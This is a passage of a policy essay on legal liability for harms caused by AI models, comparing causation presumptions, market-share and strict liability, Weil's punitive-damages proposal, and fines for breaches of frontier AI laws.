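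These presumptions will help people like the clinic's patient, because a company that hides its test records risks losing the case. They may also make a company pay for harm it did not cause, since disproving a link can be as hard for the company as proving one is for the victim. They will probably not help the 14 poisoning victims, who cannot show that causation is "likely" when the chance is 29%. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a hospital network could not use the Directive to recover its lost income. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

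### Market shares, strict liability and near misses

Courts have occasionally made companies pay without knowing which of them caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The drug caused cancer in some daughters years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court ruled that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would pay according to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills.

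If the four extra poisonings came from several chatbots and one developer had half the market, that developer would pay for two of them under the Sindell rule. Over many cases, each company pays for roughly the harm it caused, and victims need not identify which chatbot harmed them. But they must still show that some chatbot did, which the poisoning victims cannot. The women who sued over DES could show the cause more easily because one of the cancers the drug caused was otherwise extremely rare in young women.

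The companies that made the drug DES used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in safety. If two developers each have half the market, and the careful one caused one poisoning while the careless one caused three, market-share liability charges each of them for two. The careful developer pays twice what it should. A court could adjust the shares by how often each model gives dangerous advice in a standard test, but the companies would fight over the test. A developer that gives away its model's weights has no clear market share. Few American courts have applied the rule to products other than DES.

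Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. It suits a new technology because a judge does not have to decide which safety tests a sensible developer would have run, and because developers know more than anyone else about the risks. Critics object that developers would pay for misuse they could not have prevented, and might hold back useful models or raise prices. Deployers and users might also take less care if the developer always paid.

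However, strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent the four extra poisonings, which cost $4 million. A strictly liable developer still has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, because all 14 victims would fail to prove causation. Strict liability therefore needs a presumption of causation or proportional damages to work for harms like these. It is also uncertain whether US product liability covers chatbots. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case let product liability claims over the app's design go ahead, but the case settled before trial.

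In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to deter catastrophes that no company could pay for. He would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents, which a company can pay for, when the conduct that caused them also risked a catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 10% chance of a small accident that exposes the same flaw. To make the developer bear the $100 million on average, a court would have to award $1 billion after the small accident.

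Tracing is easier after a small accident, because the company, its logs and its staff are still there, and small accidents will be more common than catastrophes. But a jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. For a $10 trillion disaster, the award would be $10 billion if the jury put the chance at 1 in 1,000, but $100 million if it put the chance at 1 in 100,000. The constitutional limit on punitive awards is another obstacle, since a $1 billion award for an accident that did $5 million of damage would be 200 times the compensation. Weil's method would not apply to a near miss that injures nobody, because no one would have a reason to sue for damages.

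### Punishing the breach instead of the harm

The frontier AI laws avoid most of these difficulties because they penalise a breach whether or not anyone is hurt. In the invented cases described earlier, the combined chance of a penalty was about 8% for a skipped internal review and 1.5% for harm from an AI-assisted attack.

Critics object that such laws reward paperwork. A developer can publish a thorough framework, file every report on time and still release a dangerous model, while a more careful developer pays a penalty for a late form. Duties to write plans may change little if nobody checks what the plans achieve. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, but most of these states did not require factories to carry out the plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories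 in these states with factories in other states. Factories with planning duties cut their toxic releases more than the others, but the difference disappeared after about six years.

Her results suggest that planning duties have an effect, but that regulators cannot rely on it to last. Audits and repeat tests can extend the effect if they examine the model as well as the documents. Legislators can also set the largest penalties for conduct that directly affects safety, such as releasing a model before finishing a promised test.

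The other part of the objection is that a breach may turn out to be harmless, as when a developer is fined for skipping a review of a model that proves safe. But the developer did not know the model was safe when it skipped the review. Police arrest drunk drivers who would have got home without hitting anyone, because the decision to drive was dangerous. If the state punished only those who crashed, equally reckless drivers would get very different punishments depending on luck.

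Penalties can still reflect how dangerous a breach was. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The breach adds $2 million of expected harm. If the chance of punishment is 8%, the fine must be $25 million for the expected penalty to equal that harm. A typing error in a transparency report adds almost no expected harm, so a warning is enough. California's $1 million cap rules out a $25 million fine.

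A regulator can penalise a company only for breaking a duty that someone thought to write down. Liability for harm avoids this weakness, because a company that may have to pay for any injury has a reason to look for dangers that no law or framework mentions. The two approaches can also support each other. In many American states, courts treat breaking a safety statute as a failure to take reasonable care towards the people the statute protects. If courts treated the frontier laws this way, an injured person could rely on the state's proof that a developer had skipped a test, but would still have to show that the test would have prevented the injury.
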